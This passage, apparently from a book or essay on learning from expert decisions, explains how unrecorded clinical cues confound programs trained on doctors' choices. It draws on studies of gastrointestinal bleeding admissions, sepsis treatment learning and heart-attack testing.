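A learner would like to know whether doctors are using information that the data leave out, even without knowing what it is. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this. Let $X$ be the recorded cues, $\hat Y$ the doctor's decision and $Y$ what later happened to the patient. If the doctor has no useful information beyond $X$, then among patients with the same $X$ her decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes:

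$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

The test looks for evidence against this:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded cues are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count how many decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real decisions nearly always produce fewer errors than the shuffled ones, the doctors knew something that isn't in $X$.

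Alur and colleagues tried it on the records of 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The recorded cues were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The doctor decided whether to admit each patient. Admission counted as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or would have had to come back; otherwise, the correct decision was to send the patient home.

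| | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made a smaller share of correct decisions than a simple cut-off would have, mainly because they admitted so many people to be safe. Yet they clearly had extra information. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine items, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who didn't. If they had known nothing beyond the nine items, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries.

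Alur and colleagues suggest that one such piece of information is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score leaves this out, and the patient's file may too. But the test can't identify the extra information. Some of it may be elsewhere in the hospital's records, since $X$ contained only nine items.

The decision to admit may also have affected the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed can have an urgent procedure that a patient at home can't, which would make admissions look better informed than they were. The study reduces this problem because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and because patients who had to come back within 30 days counted as having done badly. Alur and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

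The test also misses any hidden cue that is unrelated to the outcome. Alur and colleagues mention a finding that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. A learner would need the football results to predict those judges' decisions, but the test would count the effect of the games as noise. It would also miss an obstetrician's reaction to her previous delivery, which a learner would likewise need to know about.

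### When sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors' unrecorded reasons are most harmful when a program is designed to improve on doctors by learning from their results. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London presented in 2018. It used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis to learn which doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure were followed by survival. Patients were least likely to die when their doctors had given the doses the program would have chosen.

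That sounds persuasive, but consider 200 patients whose files are identical. Half of them look gravely ill to anyone at the bedside, and the doctor gives 80 of these a high dose. She gives it to only 20 of the others. Suppose the high dose helps everybody:

| | Deaths with the high dose | Deaths with the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Look gravely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Look less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
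| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

A program given only the bottom row will infer that the high dose nearly doubles the risk of death. If it then gives everyone the low dose, 60 of the 200 patients will die, compared with 51 under the doctor. If a behavioural clone gave the high dose to a random half of the patients, 52 or 53 would die, so in this example it's safer to copy the doctor blindly than to learn from her results.

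Critics of the AI Clinician raised this sort of problem. In guidelines published in 2019, Omer Gottesman and others told readers to ask whether such a program has access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. The same question applies to newer work. A 2025 study in *JAMA* used the same kind of learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a drug for low blood pressure, and again found lower mortality when doctors had acted as the program recommended. The researchers adjusted for differences in the records, but doctors who departed from the recommendation may have seen something that nobody recorded. A trial that assigned the treatment at random would remove that doubt.

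The size of the problem is easier to see in heart-attack testing, because researchers added one of the missing cues. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (*Diagnosing Physician Error*, 2019) trained a program on visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital, using the results of patients whom doctors had tested for a blocked artery, and then applied it to untested patients. Taken at face value, its predictions implied, implausibly, that testing the high-risk patients in this group would find 2,738 blockages, ten times as many as the doctors had found in that part of the data.

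The doctors had the patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, but the program didn't. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the tracings for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for every untested patient in the highest-risk group. Many of the decisions not to test that looked like oversights were sensible responses to a tracing.

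### Too simple a model of risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the untested patients, rather than assuming that the doctors were wrong whenever the program disagreed with them. In the two highest-risk groups, 8.3% of these patients had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, although guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%. Even if the doctors had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment, they should have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk untested patients who had no ECG, the rate was still 4.3%.

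The study also compared patients who happened to arrive during different shifts, since doctors tested more patients on some shifts than on others. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were less likely to die within a year, by about 2.5 percentage points, while low-risk patients did not benefit. Yet 62% of the tests that doctors ordered cost more than $150,000 for each year of life saved. So doctors tested too many people while missing some who needed testing, and a general eagerness to test can't explain both.

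To find out why, Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted a series of formulas to the test results, each using a different number of the 16,405 available variables. The formula that best predicted new patients' test results used 224 variables, while the one that best matched the doctors' choices of whom to test used only 49. The extra information in the larger formula helped predict who had a blockage but was unrelated to whom the doctors tested. The doctors seem to have weighted the 49 variables fairly well and neglected many others that were individually minor but mattered together.

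The figure of 49 isn't the number of cues each doctor used, because the researchers pooled the decisions of all the doctors in the department, and a variable that only a few of them used could still help. Studies with paper patients, which can analyze each doctor separately, found about four cues per doctor. The method also chooses somewhat arbitrarily among correlated variables, so the list of 49 doesn't show which cues the doctors used. The comparison with 224 is more informative than either number alone.

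Chest pain stood out among the variables that doctors did use. Patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think that doctors overweight symptoms that are typical of a heart attack. In the model they borrow from psychology, the doctor's estimate for a patient with symptom $M$ is

$$P(B \mid M) \times g\!\left(\frac{P(M \mid B)}{P(M \mid \text{not } B)}\right)$$

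where $B$ is a blockage and $g$ is a function that increases with the ratio in the brackets. The ratio says how much more common the symptom is in people with a blockage than in people without one. It has already gone into the correct probability, $P(B \mid M)$, so a doctor who judges like this counts it twice. As the model predicts, patients with typical symptoms got more tests than equally high-risk patients whose danger came from other things. Doctors also gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs.

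However, the file contains only the words "chest pain", while the doctor hears whether the pain is crushing or came on after a heavy lunch, and she may be responding partly to that. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call these results suggestive because an observed cue can be related to unobserved ones in complicated ways.

### Which cues to copy

A learner used only to forecast how many tests a hospital will run next month should reproduce even the jump in testing at age 40. But if the learner will be used to treat patients, it should copy the expert's use of a cue only if patients do better when treatment depends on that cue.

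The 80th birthday fails that test, because we know independently that arteries don't suddenly change on that day. But age still matters, so the learner should smooth out the jump instead of discarding age. Smoothing doesn't show how often surgeons should operate, since they may have operated too often before the birthday or too rarely after it. Olenski warned, in comments to Advisory Board, against concluding that surgeons should do a lot more bypasses on 80-year-olds.

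The previous delivery is easier to deal with. A mother's file doesn't normally mention the doctor's last patient, so a clone trained on these files will leave that influence out without anyone having to decide whether it should. The influence could even be useful. Tradeoffs, a health-policy news outlet, points out that it works a bit like a coin toss, giving some mothers a caesarean and others a vaginal delivery for reasons unrelated to their own condition. Comparing these mothers could show which method is better for whom, but the influence is so weak that the comparison would need a huge number of births.

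Chest pain should have a lower weight, but not zero, because it does raise the risk of a blockage. The learner can't find the right weight by fitting the doctors' decisions more closely, since those decisions contain the error. It needs data on outcomes, including those of untested patients. A learner could also choose more carefully which doctors to imitate, since doctors in the same hospital with more years of experience ordered fewer tests and matched them better to patients' risk.

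An apparent mistake may also be a response to information missing from the file, as many of the decisions not to test were. If a learner sees a doctor refer a feverish child whose recorded signs are all normal, it will probably treat the referral as a mistake and learn to send such children home. The practice could prevent this by adding a box to the form for doctors to tick when they feel uneasy. The emergency departments could ask every bleeding patient about blood thinners and record the answer, then run the test again to see whether doctors still know something the file leaves out.
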